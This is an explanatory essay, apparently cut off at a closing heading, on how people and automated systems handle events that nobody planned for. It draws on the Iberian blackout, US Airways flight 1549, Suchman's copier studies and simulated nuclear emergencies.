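# Handling unanticipated situations in human-automation interaction

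## What makes a situation unanticipated

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that run partly on their own. One of its older problems concerns situations that nobody planned for, such as the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Voltage on the grid rose so fast that generators disconnected themselves one after another, and the whole system collapsed within half a minute. An automatic defence that cuts off some customers when generation falls short switched on as intended, but according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), it could not stop what was Europe's first collapse from overvoltage. The power engineer Bialek (2026) adds that the defence made matters worse because the disconnected customers had been helping to hold the voltage down, so cutting them off pushed it higher and more generators tripped.

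Automation, in this field, means any machinery that does a job without a person directing each step, from a thermostat to an autopilot. An operator is the person who supervises or controls it, on site or remotely. A preplanned response, or script, is a course of action fixed in advance for a class of situations. It may be a written procedure for people or code for a machine, like the rule that cut off Spanish and Portuguese customers when the grid's frequency fell. Every hazardous industry relies on scripts because they deal with most events quickly and well, but problems arise when an event has no script.

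### Three classes of event

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sorts events in complex plants by how new they are, first to the operators and then to the designers.

When the house is chilly in the morning, the owner turns up the thermostat. This is a familiar event because the owner has done it hundreds of times. One day the boiler stops and shows a fault code for low water pressure. The owner has never seen the code, but the manufacturer expected the fault, so the manual has a page about it and there is a valve for topping up the water. Vicente and Rasmussen call this an unfamiliar but anticipated event. Now suppose the boiler sets its water temperature using an online weather service, and after an update the service sends it readings for Birmingham, Alabama, instead of Birmingham, England. On a freezing January night the radiators go lukewarm. No part has failed,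 so there is no fault code, and the manual doesn't cover the problem. This event is unfamiliar and unanticipated, so the owner has to improvise.

The pressure fault and the weather mix-up are equally new to the owner, and differ only in that the manufacturer anticipated the first years earlier. An event's novelty therefore has to be judged separately for the owner and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's side can change over time. If enough customers complain, the manufacturer may add a check and a fault code for the mix-up, which makes it an anticipated event, though the next owner to encounter it will be just as puzzled at first. Something similar is under way on the Iberian grid, where the ENTSO-E panel recommended that defence plans take account of fast changes in voltage.

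An event may or may not be familiar to operators, and designers may or may not have anticipated it. Vicente and Rasmussen list three of the four possible combinations, leaving out events that operators know well but designers never considered. Such events do occur, since plants have many quirks that staff have learned to live with, but they are less of a worry because experienced operators already have a way of dealing with them.

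"Unanticipated" is also narrower than "unexpected". *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, defines the unexpected as a mismatch between what people perceive and what they expected, which they cannot immediately understand or manage. An engine failure during take-off can be unexpected in this sense, but it was anticipated, since the crew has a checklist and has practised the drill. The review cites a study of anaesthetists who made the same distinction. They had imagined some complications beforehand, without knowing when they would occur, and had never thought of others. Only the complications they had never thought of come close to what Vicente and Rasmussen mean, and even then somebody else may have thought of them and written a procedure.

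### Why nobody can write the full list

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a list of design-basis events. Vicente and Rasmussen, drawing on the task force that studied the Three Mile Island accident, stress that this list is representative, not exhaustive. Designers pick classes of scenario that they judge likely and severe enough to be worth the effort. Power grids have a similar standard, the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single component. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, attributed the 2025 blackout to a combination of factors that went beyond that criterion.

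An event can therefore lack a procedure either because nobody imagined it or because somebody imagined it and decided not to plan for it. United Airlines flight 232 is an example of the second kind. On 19 July 1989 the DC-10's tail engine broke apart in cruise, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The aircraft crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa, and 111 of the 296 people on board died, by the count of the US accident investigators, the NTSB (1990). According to the NTSB's full report, the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had all considered a total loss of hydraulic control so remote that it needed no procedure. The closest situation the crew had practised was the loss of two of the three systems. They steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines.

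Foreseeing an event does not guarantee a usable procedure for it, and sometimes the only remedy is to change the machine. The investigators put DC-10 pilots in a simulator with the same damage and found that they could control speed, direction and touchdown point separately but hardly ever all at once, partly because a change in thrust took 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. They concluded that crews could not be trained to land such an aircraft safely, and the regulator ordered a change to the hydraulic system.

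There is a more general argument that the list will always fall short. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats control as a game. A disturbance picks a row of a table; the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column; the cell where they meet is the outcome. In this small table the regulator is trying to get the outcome *a*:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
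|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always succeed by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Ashby then considers only tables like this one, in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so no single response gives the same result against two different disturbances. If we add a fourth disturbance under that rule, its row cannot contain *a*, because every column already has one, and the regulator fails against that disturbance whatever response it chooses.

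In general, *r* disturbances and *c* responses leave at least *r/c* different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, even the best regulator leaves at least three outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and usually wrote it as V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V, the variety, is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. To hold the outcome at one value, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

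Real systems often break the condition about columns, because one response can work against many different faults, as shutting down a reactor does. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, also subtracts a term for buffering, the disturbance that a system absorbs without anyone acting, as thick insulation does on a cold night. It gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment through only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. This is much of the reason a modest set of scripts can handle so many situations.

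The law describes what follows if the disturbances that need separate responses outnumber the available responses. It doesn't show that they do, so it doesn't prove that unanticipated events must happen. It seems safe to assume that disturbances outnumber responses in large plants, where thousands of parts can fail in combination. But Ashby's game is also easier than running a control room, because the regulator always knows which disturbance has occurred. Someone facing an unanticipated event may have a good response available without knowing that it applies. Vicente and Rasmussen draw the practical lesson that the designer, the machine or the operator has to handle the complexity of a process. In an unanticipated event, most of that work falls to the operator.

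### Skill, rule and knowledge

What the operator can do at that point depends on how people control their own actions. The standard account, Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), distinguishes three levels of control.

At the skill level, a person acts smoothly and without conscious attention, as when the owner of the cold house reaches for the thermostat while thinking about something else. At the rule level, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule, such as "this code means low pressure, so open the valve". The rule may come from experience or from a manual, and the person can usually say what it was. At the knowledge level, the person has no rule to apply, so they have to work out the goal, picture how the system functions, think up a plan and test it, either in their head or by trying it out. The owner with the lukewarm radiators might wonder what determines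 the water temperature, check the outdoor reading on the display, and notice that it is 19 degrees even though there is frost on the window.

The lower two levels depend on having met the situation before, or on someone else having met it and written down what to do. In an unanticipated event, neither has happened, so people have to rely on analysis. Vicente and Rasmussen describe analysis as slow, laborious and step-by-step, and as error-prone because working memory holds so little. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but clustered around the right answer. Arithmetic gave more answers that were exactly right, but the spread was more than ten times as wide because some of the errors were very large.

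People sometimes handle novel situations without analysis. Gary Klein and colleagues studied over a hundred difficult decisions made during non-routine incidents in fire fighting, military operations and engineering design, and found that experts often still relied on recognising something typical and acting on it. Vicente and Rasmussen report this work but point out that in a high-technology plant the properties that matter usually cannot be seen with the naked eye. A fire commander can look at the smoke, but a reactor operator has to infer the state of the core from instruments chosen with particular faults in mind.

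Recognition can also keep people at the wrong level. An earlier paper, *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969), retells how the astronomer Lalande, while mapping stars in 1795, found that one of them had moved since a previous night. Because stars should not move like that, he crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. The object was Neptune, which astronomers did not discover for another half century. Lalande was following a good routine, under which a measurement error was much more likely than a moving star. The same paper describes thirty trials in which skilled technicians repaired faulty electronic instruments while thinking aloud. They tended to work through their usual sequence of checks even when the instrument's own display pointed closely to the fault. This usually worked, which makes the habit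 hard to drop in the rare cases where it fails.

The type of error changes with the level of control. A slip is an error of execution, as when the owner means to turn the heating up but turns it down. A mistake is an error of intention, as when the owner wrongly decides that air is trapped in the radiators and bleeds them correctly. Vicente and Rasmussen hold that slips are the main limit on performance in routine events and mistakes are the main limit in unanticipated ones. Designers can prevent slips with clear labels and well-spaced controls, but these don't help someone who has misunderstood the situation.

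### How much accident records can show

Vicente and Rasmussen also make the bolder claim that unanticipated events are the major cause of life-threatening accidents. Part of their evidence comes from two Risø reviews. They summarise these as showing that errors arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have, though Rasmussen's own 1969 account is more careful.

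The nuclear review covered 29 serious cases from 1959 to 1965: fifteen at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle it remotely. Most began during non-routine work such as start-up, experiments or maintenance. Roughly three quarters began with something a person did, but a simple accidental movement mattered much in only three cases. Rasmussen thought this was presumably because designers had already guarded against such movements. In nearly every case, the operators could have chosen and carried out the right action if they had known the true state of the plant. The review of about a hundred air accidents found a similar pattern, with most failures occurring in complex situations where pilots had to weigh many things at once.

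This is decent evidence that people struggle to identify what is happening when work departs from routine, but weaker evidence about what designers failed to foresee. In about a third of the nuclear cases, someone had not followed a prescribed procedure, so whoever wrote the procedure had anticipated the danger. The typical air accident was a landing in bad weather, which aircraft designers know about. Many of these situations seem to have been anticipated but unfamiliar to the people involved, or simply difficult.

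Rasmussen admitted that the cases were few and the judgements subjective, and he had chosen to focus on failures to correct problems rather than on how they began. A deeper difficulty with any such review is that a fault handled by a script leads to no accident, so the better designers handle foreseen events, the fewer of them appear in the record. Unforeseen events will therefore make up a high share of the accidents reviewed, even if they are rare and operators usually recover from them. Rasmussen later raised a different doubt in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry came from organisations drifting towards danger under pressure to cut costs, which differs from an operator meeting a novel event.

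A fair comparison of the classes must also count the successes. A 2005 NASA report, which Paries and Somvang cite, comes closer to doing this. Using reports that aviation staff filed voluntarily, it found that crews handled over 86 percent of "textbook" emergencies (those with a checklist) well, but only about 7 percent of the others. Paries and Somvang conclude that the lack of anticipation disrupts a crew more than the severity of the threat does. The figures do not quite establish that, because people choose which events to report, and emergencies without a checklist may be harder in themselves, as flight 232 was. Still, the gap is so wide that I would be surprised if selection explained all of it.

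## How a preplanned response fails

When a boiler shows its low-pressure code, the owner looks in the manual, opens the filling valve until the gauge reads 1.5 bar, and closes it again. This script has four parts. The fault code is the trigger, which signals when to use the script. Opening and closing the valve are the steps. The 1.5 bar reading is the exit, the point at which the owner stops or turns to something else. The fourth part is the conditions the manual's writer assumed, such as an accurate gauge and water in the mains. These are seldom written down, so they are easy to overlook.

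### Six kinds of failure

The plainest failure is that no script matches, as in the weather mix-up and on flight 232.

A script may also seem to fit a situation when it doesn't. If the sensor behind both the fault code and the gauge sticks at a low value, the usual code appears and the owner keeps adding water to a system that is already full. In other cases, the right script exists but the operator cannot get to it. In some simulated nuclear emergencies, the steps crews were following never led to the procedure that fitted the fault.

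Even when an operator reaches the right script, a condition it assumes may be false, as when the water mains are dry. The steps may also work as intended but defeat another goal. On the Iberian grid, cutting off customers to protect the frequency pushed the voltage higher.

Some preplanned responses fail only when many machines use them at once and overload a resource they share. A driverless taxi that stops at a dead traffic light and asks a remote worker for help is behaving sensibly, but during a blackout in San Francisco, so many taxis asked at once that the workers fell behind.

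Adding a script helps when none exists for the situation, but it doesn't correct false assumptions in existing scripts. It also gives the operator more scripts to search through, which makes it more likely that they will choose the wrong one or run out of time looking for the right one.

### How much a set of scripts can cover

A small set of scripts can still be useful, even though it covers few of a machine's possible states. A machine with 20 parts, each either working or failed, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. Of these, 20 have a single fault and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 have a pair of faults. A designer who writes a script for each of these needs 210 scripts. Including the state with no faults, that covers 211 states, or about one in 5,000.

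The problem looks more manageable when we consider how likely the states are. Suppose that on any given occasion each part has failed with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The chance of exactly *k* faults is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of 20, times 0.01<sup>*k*</sup>, times 0.99<sup>20 − *k*</sup>.

| Number of faults | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% |
| 1 | 16.5% |
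| 2 | 1.6% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% |

Scripts for up to two faults therefore cover about 99.9 percent of occasions, but on most of those occasions nothing has failed and no script is needed. When something has failed, the scripts still cover about 99.4 percent of cases, so operators have to improvise in about one case in 180.

This result assumes that the parts fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 parts sit in a basement that floods on one occasion in 100, and that each part has an even chance of failing in a flood. A flood is a common-cause event, one that disturbs many parts of a system at once. To keep the comparison fair, suppose also that each part's failure probability is only about 0.005 when there is no flood, so that it still fails on one occasion in 100 overall.

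During a flood, all 1,048,576 states are equally likely, and the scripts cover only one in 5,000 of them. The share of all occasions with three or more faults rises from about 0.1 percent to 1 percent. When something has failed, operators now lack a script nearly one time in ten, instead of one in 180. Each part's individual failure rate is the same as before, so an engineer who checked the parts separately would not see the change.

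The calculation underestimates preplanned responses in one respect, because a single response, such as shutting the machine down, may deal with thousands of states. But it also overestimates them, because it assumes that the operator finds the right script and that the script's assumptions hold, and it leaves out events like the weather mix-up, which are not among the million states because no part fails.

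### A checklist written for 20,000 feet

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine took in at least two birds weighing about eight pounds each, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Having two engines protects an aircraft as long as they rarely fail together, but a flock of birds can disable both at once, which makes it a common-cause event. The aircraft came down in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

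The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for a failure above 20,000 feet. Airbus reasoned that a double failure was most likely at high altitude because its aircraft spend most of their time there. It had not considered writing a checklist for low altitude. The geese struck at about 2,800 feet. Flying time is a reasonable guide to where independent failures will happen, but large birds mostly fly low. Bird strikes had destroyed 26 large transport aircraft since 1960, and 93 percent of those strikes happened during take-off or landing, at about 500 feet or less.

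The trigger worked well. The aircraft's cockpit display normally shows the crew what has failed and what to do, but a double engine failure was one of six exceptions that required pilots to use a paper handbook. The first officer, who had just finished training, recognised the exception and found the page quickly.

The checklist was written for conditions that did not hold. Part 1 was mostly about restarting the engines, and one step required a speed of 300 knots, enough for the air to spin the engine. After the bird strike the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots. A later step was to switch the engines off, wait 30 seconds and switch them on again. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds on restart attempts that could not have worked, because combustion had never stopped and the damage was mechanical. The crew could not have known this, since no commercial engine could diagnose such damage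 for its pilots.

The crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in Part 1 of the checklist, according to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*. They never started Parts 2 and 3, which covered gliding speed and ditching, even though the ditching guidance fitted their situation best. The checklist was long partly because Airbus had added the ditching steps in 2005 so that crews would not have to jump from one procedure to another, which crews in previous accidents had found hard.

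A long checklist can fail because there isn't time to finish it. The NTSB compares the case with Swissair flight 111, which crashed in 1998 after a fire on board. The crew's checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the plane crashed about 20 minutes after the fire was discovered.

Much of what helped flight 1549 was done without the checklist. About ten seconds after the strike, before asking for the checklist, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. This was the eleventh step in Part 1, so the crew would not have reached it by working in order. The unit kept the aircraft's electrical supply going, along with the computer protections that help prevent a stall. The captain also decided against trying for LaGuardia or for Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. When investigators later tested that choice in a simulator, pilots who knew what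 was coming and turned back at once reached a runway in 8 of 15 attempts. In the only attempt that included a 35-second delay for working out what had happened, the pilot did not reach a runway.

Improvising had drawbacks too. The captain thought the aircraft had stayed at a safe speed, but the flight recorder showed that it flew too slowly for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin against a stall, which contributed to the hard landing and the damage to the fuselage. The aircraft had an automatic low-speed warning, but it never sounded because warnings about approaching terrain suppressed it. Airbus had ranked the alerts this way to avoid overloading pilots. The ranking is normally sensible, but over the Hudson the terrain warnings were about a surface the crew meant to land on, and they kept sounding, so the crew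 missed a speed alert that might have helped them land more softly.

The captain's departure from the checklist is easy to admire because everyone lived. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook review experiments in which people judged the same decision more harshly after a bad outcome than after a neutral one, and a good outcome probably makes a decision look better in much the same way. The NTSB asked for a checklist that covered a double engine failure at low altitude, and did not conclude that pilots should rely less on checklists. It also asked for "gates" in emergency checklists generally, such as a line that sends the crew straight to a later step if they are below 3,000 feet. A gate makes pilots check an assumed condition that they might otherwise never think about.

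The investigators also wanted airlines to change their training. US Airways had practised the failure of both engines from 25,000 feet, and in its simulator sessions one engine always restarted. Its pilots therefore never had to practise what to do if neither engine restarted.

### Plans as resources for action

The captain used the checklist without letting it determine everything they did. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that people use all plans this way. She was disputing a view then common in cognitive science, that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan already in the person's head. On that view, a vague plan is defective and needs more detail.

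Suchman thought this got the relation between plans and action backwards. People make plans before they act and give tidy accounts afterwards, but what they do depends on circumstances that neither the plan nor the account contains. She borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man goes round a supermarket with a list. The list settles what should end up in the trolley, but not which aisle to take first, how to choose between brands or what to do about a blocked aisle, and nobody would want a list that tried to cover all this. People use a plan as a resource while acting, and its vagueness leaves them room to adapt.

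The problem of unanticipated events therefore seems to go beyond a shortage of scripts, because even when a script fits, someone has to work out what it means in the situation at hand. Suchman (1983) had already described the attempt to make office procedures complete as "an endless task". Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, illustrates the same point with a story from Xerox, where Suchman worked. Customers could use only a few of a copier's functions, and more detailed instructions overwhelmed them, so someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.

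Xerox tried an "expert help system", a computer attached to a large copier. Users answered questions about the job they wanted done, and the program selected a plan and displayed its instructions a few at a time. Sensors registered covers opening and closing, paper going into the trays and choices made on the screen, but the machine could not detect what users said or looked at, or whether a document was on the glass.

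After each change, the program checked the plan backwards from the last step until it found an unmet requirement, then displayed the instruction for that step. This often worked well. For example, when two users restarted a job with their document already in place, the program skipped the steps they had done, and they carried on without noticing anything unusual.

Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time, some of them in pairs, since partners tend to tell each other what they think is going on. She transcribed the films in four columns: user actions the machine could not detect, user actions it could detect, the machine's response, and the designer's reason for that response. By comparing the columns, she could see where the user's understanding and the program's plan diverged.

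In one case, two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. They had to load all the pages together, but they put in only the first. The sensors detected paper in the tray, which was enough for the machine to proceed, and it printed four copies of page one. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, looking at the screen. The screen showed only that the copies were ready, which she took as a yes, so she put in page two. The program treated this as a finished job with an original still in the tray, and it displayed the instruction to remove the original. She thought she already had. Neither she nor the machine could proceed, and nothing on the screen pointed to the mistake several steps earlier, a situation Suchman calls a garden path.

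In the opposite case, two users wanted five copies of a bound document, for which the machine first had to make a single loose master copy. When one copy came out, they concluded that something had gone wrong and looked for a way to fix it. Nothing had gone wrong, so the program gave only the next instruction. Suchman calls this a false alarm. In both cases, a human helper within earshot could have cleared up the confusion in a sentence.

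These films cannot show how often such systems fail, because Suchman chose beginners and gave them tasks that she had seen cause trouble in real offices. She admits that a designer could fix the garden path by adding a check for more than one page, but answers that other misunderstandings like it would remain. A program that infers what people are doing from a few traces will accept any wrong action that leaves the right traces. I find this argument more convincing than her general theory of action, which is hard to test and applies less well to machines. As she says, the copier's plan did determine what the copier did. The trouble came from pairing a machine that could only follow its plan with people who had to interpret it.

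Experienced workers run into a related problem. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The program chose the tests, the technician performed them and entered the results, and the program made the diagnosis. This design made the technician a data gatherer and left no proper role for what the technician already knew. In practice, the technicians met vague instructions, faults beyond the program's competence, and earlier errors that they had to notice and undo. Those who formed their own idea of the fault and redirected the program when it went wrong did better than those who passively supplied the data it requested. The technicians were not randomly assigned to these roles, so some of the difference may reflect how much they knew to begin with.

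### What checklists do well

Procedure writers reply, with good reason, that discretion causes accidents too, as some of Rasmussen's nuclear cases showed. Memory is also least reliable in an emergency, when stress narrows attention and people forget steps they know well.

*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (Arriaga et al., 2013) measured how much checklists help in surgical emergencies. In the trial, 17 operating-room teams worked through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team handled some with checklists and others from memory, chosen at random. The teams missed 23 percent of the critical steps from memory and 6 percent with checklists. Because the same teams worked both ways, differences in skill between teams cannot explain the gap.

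The teams had a checklist for every emergency they faced, so the trial only measured how much scripts help when the right one is available. Flight 1549 suggests that a good checklist can be useful even when it doesn't fit the situation, provided its users can tell which of its assumptions have failed. The first officer read out the step that required 300 knots and added "we don't have that", and the crew moved on.

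## Nuclear emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover

Operators in a nuclear control room have less freedom than the crew of flight 1549, who could skip a step that no longer made sense. When an emergency shuts down the reactor, the operators must follow written procedures step by step. These procedures took their present form after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators misread what was happening to their plant.

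### From naming the accident to checking the plant

Three Mile Island had pressurised water reactors, the most common type. In these, water flows past the hot core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. It then passes through steam generators, where its heat turns a separate supply of water, the feedwater, into steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

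On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island stopped, the pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it only showed the signal going to the valve. Reactor water was escaping, yet the level in the pressuriser went up, because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water into it. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the core melted.

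Most emergency procedures of the time were event-based. The crew first decided which accident it had, such as a leak or a broken steam pipe, and then opened the procedure for that accident. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong procedure, and two faults at once might match no procedure. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidelines, NUREG-0899, for procedures that a crew could use without identifying the accident first. In these symptom-based procedures, operators check pressures, temperatures and water levels, and the readings determine what they do next.

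The French version is called the state-oriented approach. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), a safety report on a reactor design for Britain, explains that failures can combine in an unlimited number of ways but leave the plant in a limited number of physical states. Six functions describe the state when the reactor circuit is closed. They cover the nuclear reaction, the water in the reactor circuit, the removal of heat from it, the condition of the steam generators, the water in them, and the containment, which is the sealed building around the reactor. The design has 18 emergency strategies, including one for the pool that stores fuel. If the reactor circuit is badly short of water, for example, the strategy is to inject as much water as possible, whatever caused the shortage. The crew keeps checking the state and changes strategy when the state changes, which also gives them a chance to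 recover from their own mistakes.

One strategy can thus handle many faults, which eases the requirement of Ashby's law. But a crew can follow a strategy for replacing lost water without learning which valve is leaking. The strategy also depends on the instruments being accurate when the crew checks them.

On 14 March 1993, a steam generator tube broke at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, letting radioactive reactor water into the feedwater side. The procedure relied on radiation alarms to identify this fault, but twice the alarms were off when the crew reached the relevant step. Their training had stressed strict compliance, which reinforced their decision not to repeat steps. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) recounts how the crew worked out the fault anyway and chose to enter a different procedure. This gave them another chance to diagnose it using the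 procedures, and by then the alarms had come back.

### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) tested the view that operators with symptom-based procedures only needed to read the steps and carry them out. It examined whether crews still needed situation assessment, which means building an explanation for what the plant is doing.

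The study used the training simulators of two US plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part during their regular retraining. Some were working shift crews, and others consisted of licensed administrative staff. Most crews had four or five members. Each crew faced two emergencies: a leak from the reactor circuit into a connected low-pressure system, and a loss of feedwater combined with a leaking relief valve. The two plants ran different variants of these emergencies, which gave four scenarios. After the researchers excluded some runs, 38 cases remained.

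The researchers filmed the crews, transcribed the important parts and identified every action that the current procedure step had not called for. The table shows the gap in the procedures for each scenario and how many crews worked out the fault.

| Scenario | Crews | Gap in the procedures | Crews that worked out the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into connected system, plant 1 | 11 | A step to find and stop the leak, with no instructions on how | 8 |
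| Leak into connected system, plant 2 | 9 | The right procedure existed but was mostly out of reach | 9 found the first leak, 5 also found the second |
| Loss of feedwater, plant 1 | 8 | Nothing on the leaking relief valve | 5 |
| Loss of feedwater, plant 2 | 10 | Nothing on the leaking valve, and later steps that no longer suited the plant | 5 of the 7 that had the leak |

### One crew's search for a leak

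The low-pressure system in the first emergency removes heat from the reactor after a shutdown. Valves separate it from the reactor circuit while the plant is running. If the valves leak, water at reactor pressure enters pipes that were not built for that pressure. Some of those pipes run through the auxiliary building, outside the containment.

The scenario's designers added a misleading clue. The low-pressure system has its own relief valve, which empties into a tank inside the containment. About three minutes into the event, this tank burst and set off the radiation alarms that crews would expect from an ordinary leak inside the containment. About two minutes later, a pipe broke in the auxiliary building.

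Roth and her co-authors follow Crew J, one of the crews at the first plant. Just before the reactor shut down, an alarm came on for high pressure in the low-pressure system, but it was one of many, and Crew J missed it, as did five of the other ten crews. Three and a half minutes after the shutdown, an operator noticed that the tank was hot and suggested that the leak was going there. The supervising operator, who reads out the procedure, wanted to finish the immediate actions first. After nine minutes the crew had radiation alarms in both buildings, and the supervisor told everyone to keep that in mind.

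At 16 minutes, radiation in the containment led the crew to the procedure for an ordinary leak inside it. At 29 minutes, they reached a step that required them to identify and isolate the leak, but the procedure included no instructions for doing so.

The crew spread out diagrams of the pipework and went through everything that could flow into the tank. They first suspected a line from the seals of the main pumps. The supervisor asked what would happen if they closed it. The others saw no harm, so they closed it. The reactor pressure kept falling, which ruled out that explanation.

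The supervisor then asked which alarms had printed out first, and the printout listed the high-pressure alarm that everyone had missed. By this time the broken pipe had let the pressure drop again, so the gauges no longer showed anything unusual and the printout was the only record left. At 42 minutes the reactor operator worked out that reactor water was leaking backwards through a series of one-way valves, filling the low-pressure system and lifting its relief valve.

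The crew could test this by closing another valve, but that would disable part of the emergency cooling during a loss of coolant. They reasoned that the affected pump could not push water into the reactor at the current pressure anyway, so they would lose nothing for now. The shift supervisor went to tell the manager on call, and the exercise ended shortly afterwards. The scripted fault was in a different pair of valves, but Roth and colleagues accepted either answer because both fitted all the evidence.

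Crew L had the same clues as Crew J but never traced the leak to the low-pressure system. It settled on two separate leaks, one inside the containment and one outside, which is less likely because it requires two faults at once. Ten of the 11 crews considered closing the valve that Crew J had in mind. Six closed it straight away and four held back, three of them because they had no procedure for it. Several of the crews that went ahead first checked that they could undo the action or that it would have no side effects.

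### The procedure that crews could not reach

The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, and a step in the ordinary leak procedure led to it. At that step, crews had to check whether there was radiation in the auxiliary building. Six of the nine crews reached it before any radiation had appeared, so they answered no and moved on. When the radiation arrived, they had no reason under the rules for using the procedures to go back. Two more crews had already transferred to another procedure and never saw the step. Only one crew reached the procedure for this kind of leak in the prescribed way, though three others opened it on their own initiative.

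All nine crews eventually found the trouble in the low-pressure system. Five had suspected early on that this was not an ordinary leak, because the reactor was losing water so fast that they expected more pressure and humidity in the containment than they saw. An absent symptom is easy to miss with a procedure that lists symptoms to look for, but someone with an explanation in mind knows what else should be happening.

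This scenario included a second leak, through a heat exchanger into the water that cools the plant's equipment. Five crews located this leak, one only after the instructor had told them.

Crew 9 had a different problem, with two procedures that led back to each other. Reactor pressure was rising slightly, so the first procedure directed the crew to the second, where they switched off all but one of the pumps adding water. Without those pumps the pressure fell, and the second procedure's instruction for falling pressure was to return to the start of the first. There they switched the pumps on again, the pressure rose, and they had to go back to the second procedure. Each instruction was sensible, but together they could have kept the crew repeating the same steps indefinitely while the reactor still needed cooling down.

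The crew's technical advisor, an engineer whose role the industry created after Three Mile Island, noticed the loop. The advisor suggested leaving the pumps off so that the pressure would be falling when the crew next reached the decisive question, and they could go on to the cooldown procedure. A specialist in the procedures later proposed a better way out of the loop, switching the pumps back on and then declining to transfer the second time. Both solutions required someone to understand what the procedures were for and not follow one of them exactly.

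### The relief valve that read closed

In the other emergency, the steam generators had lost their feedwater, so the reactor had no good way to shed its heat. The procedure focused on restoring the feedwater, which was urgent. One step required the crew to open the pressuriser's relief valve briefly and then close it. In the simulator, the valve was shown as closed but kept leaking, and the procedure had no guidance for a leaking valve.

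The scenario thus resembled Three Mile Island, with a loss of feedwater, a relief valve that only appeared to be shut, and eventually a pressuriser that filled up while the pressure fell. The early signs were also hard to read because the crews were cooling the plant on purpose. Cooling shrinks the water, so at first they expected the level and pressure to fall.

At the first plant, five of the eight crews recognised that steam was escaping from the pressuriser. Crew M connected the rising level with the falling pressure, suspected the relief valve and closed a second valve behind it before the leak could burst the tank it was filling. Crew E saw the same readings and remarked on nearly all of them, but treated each as a separate problem. Crew H never realised that the reactor was losing water. All three crews could see the symptoms, so more readings alone might not have helped the two that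 failed.

Closing the second valve was an easy decision because it had little downside. Four of the five crews that found the leak closed it, while the fifth worried that the valve might not reopen. It was harder to decide whether to start safety injection, the emergency pumps that force water into the reactor. Injection would make up for the leak, but it could delay the return of the feedwater. The procedure had just required the crew to block the automatic start of these pumps, with a caution that a manual start might be needed "if conditions degrade".

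Conditions did degrade, with steam forming in the reactor vessel. In at least four cases the vessel's water level dropped below 90 percent, once to 76 percent. Six crews discussed starting injection or switching to a last-resort cooling method that includes it. Four decided against it because they could find no instruction to do so. In the debriefing, six of the eight crews said they had to wait for an explicit criterion, such as a vessel level of 40 percent. The caution gave them discretion, but only four crews had read it aloud, and none mentioned it when making the decision.

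Waiting was not necessarily wrong. The supervisor of Crew E noted that the core was still being cooled, judged that the problem was "not yet critical" and put the feedwater first, which is a reasonable way to rank the two dangers. The researchers were troubled that few crews showed any sign of comparing the dangers. The exercise also stopped well before the level reached 40 percent, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited that long. At the second plant, nine of the ten crews read the caution aloud, and some treated a much smaller change, a pressuriser level below 17 percent, as enough reason to consider injection.

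### When crews overruled a step

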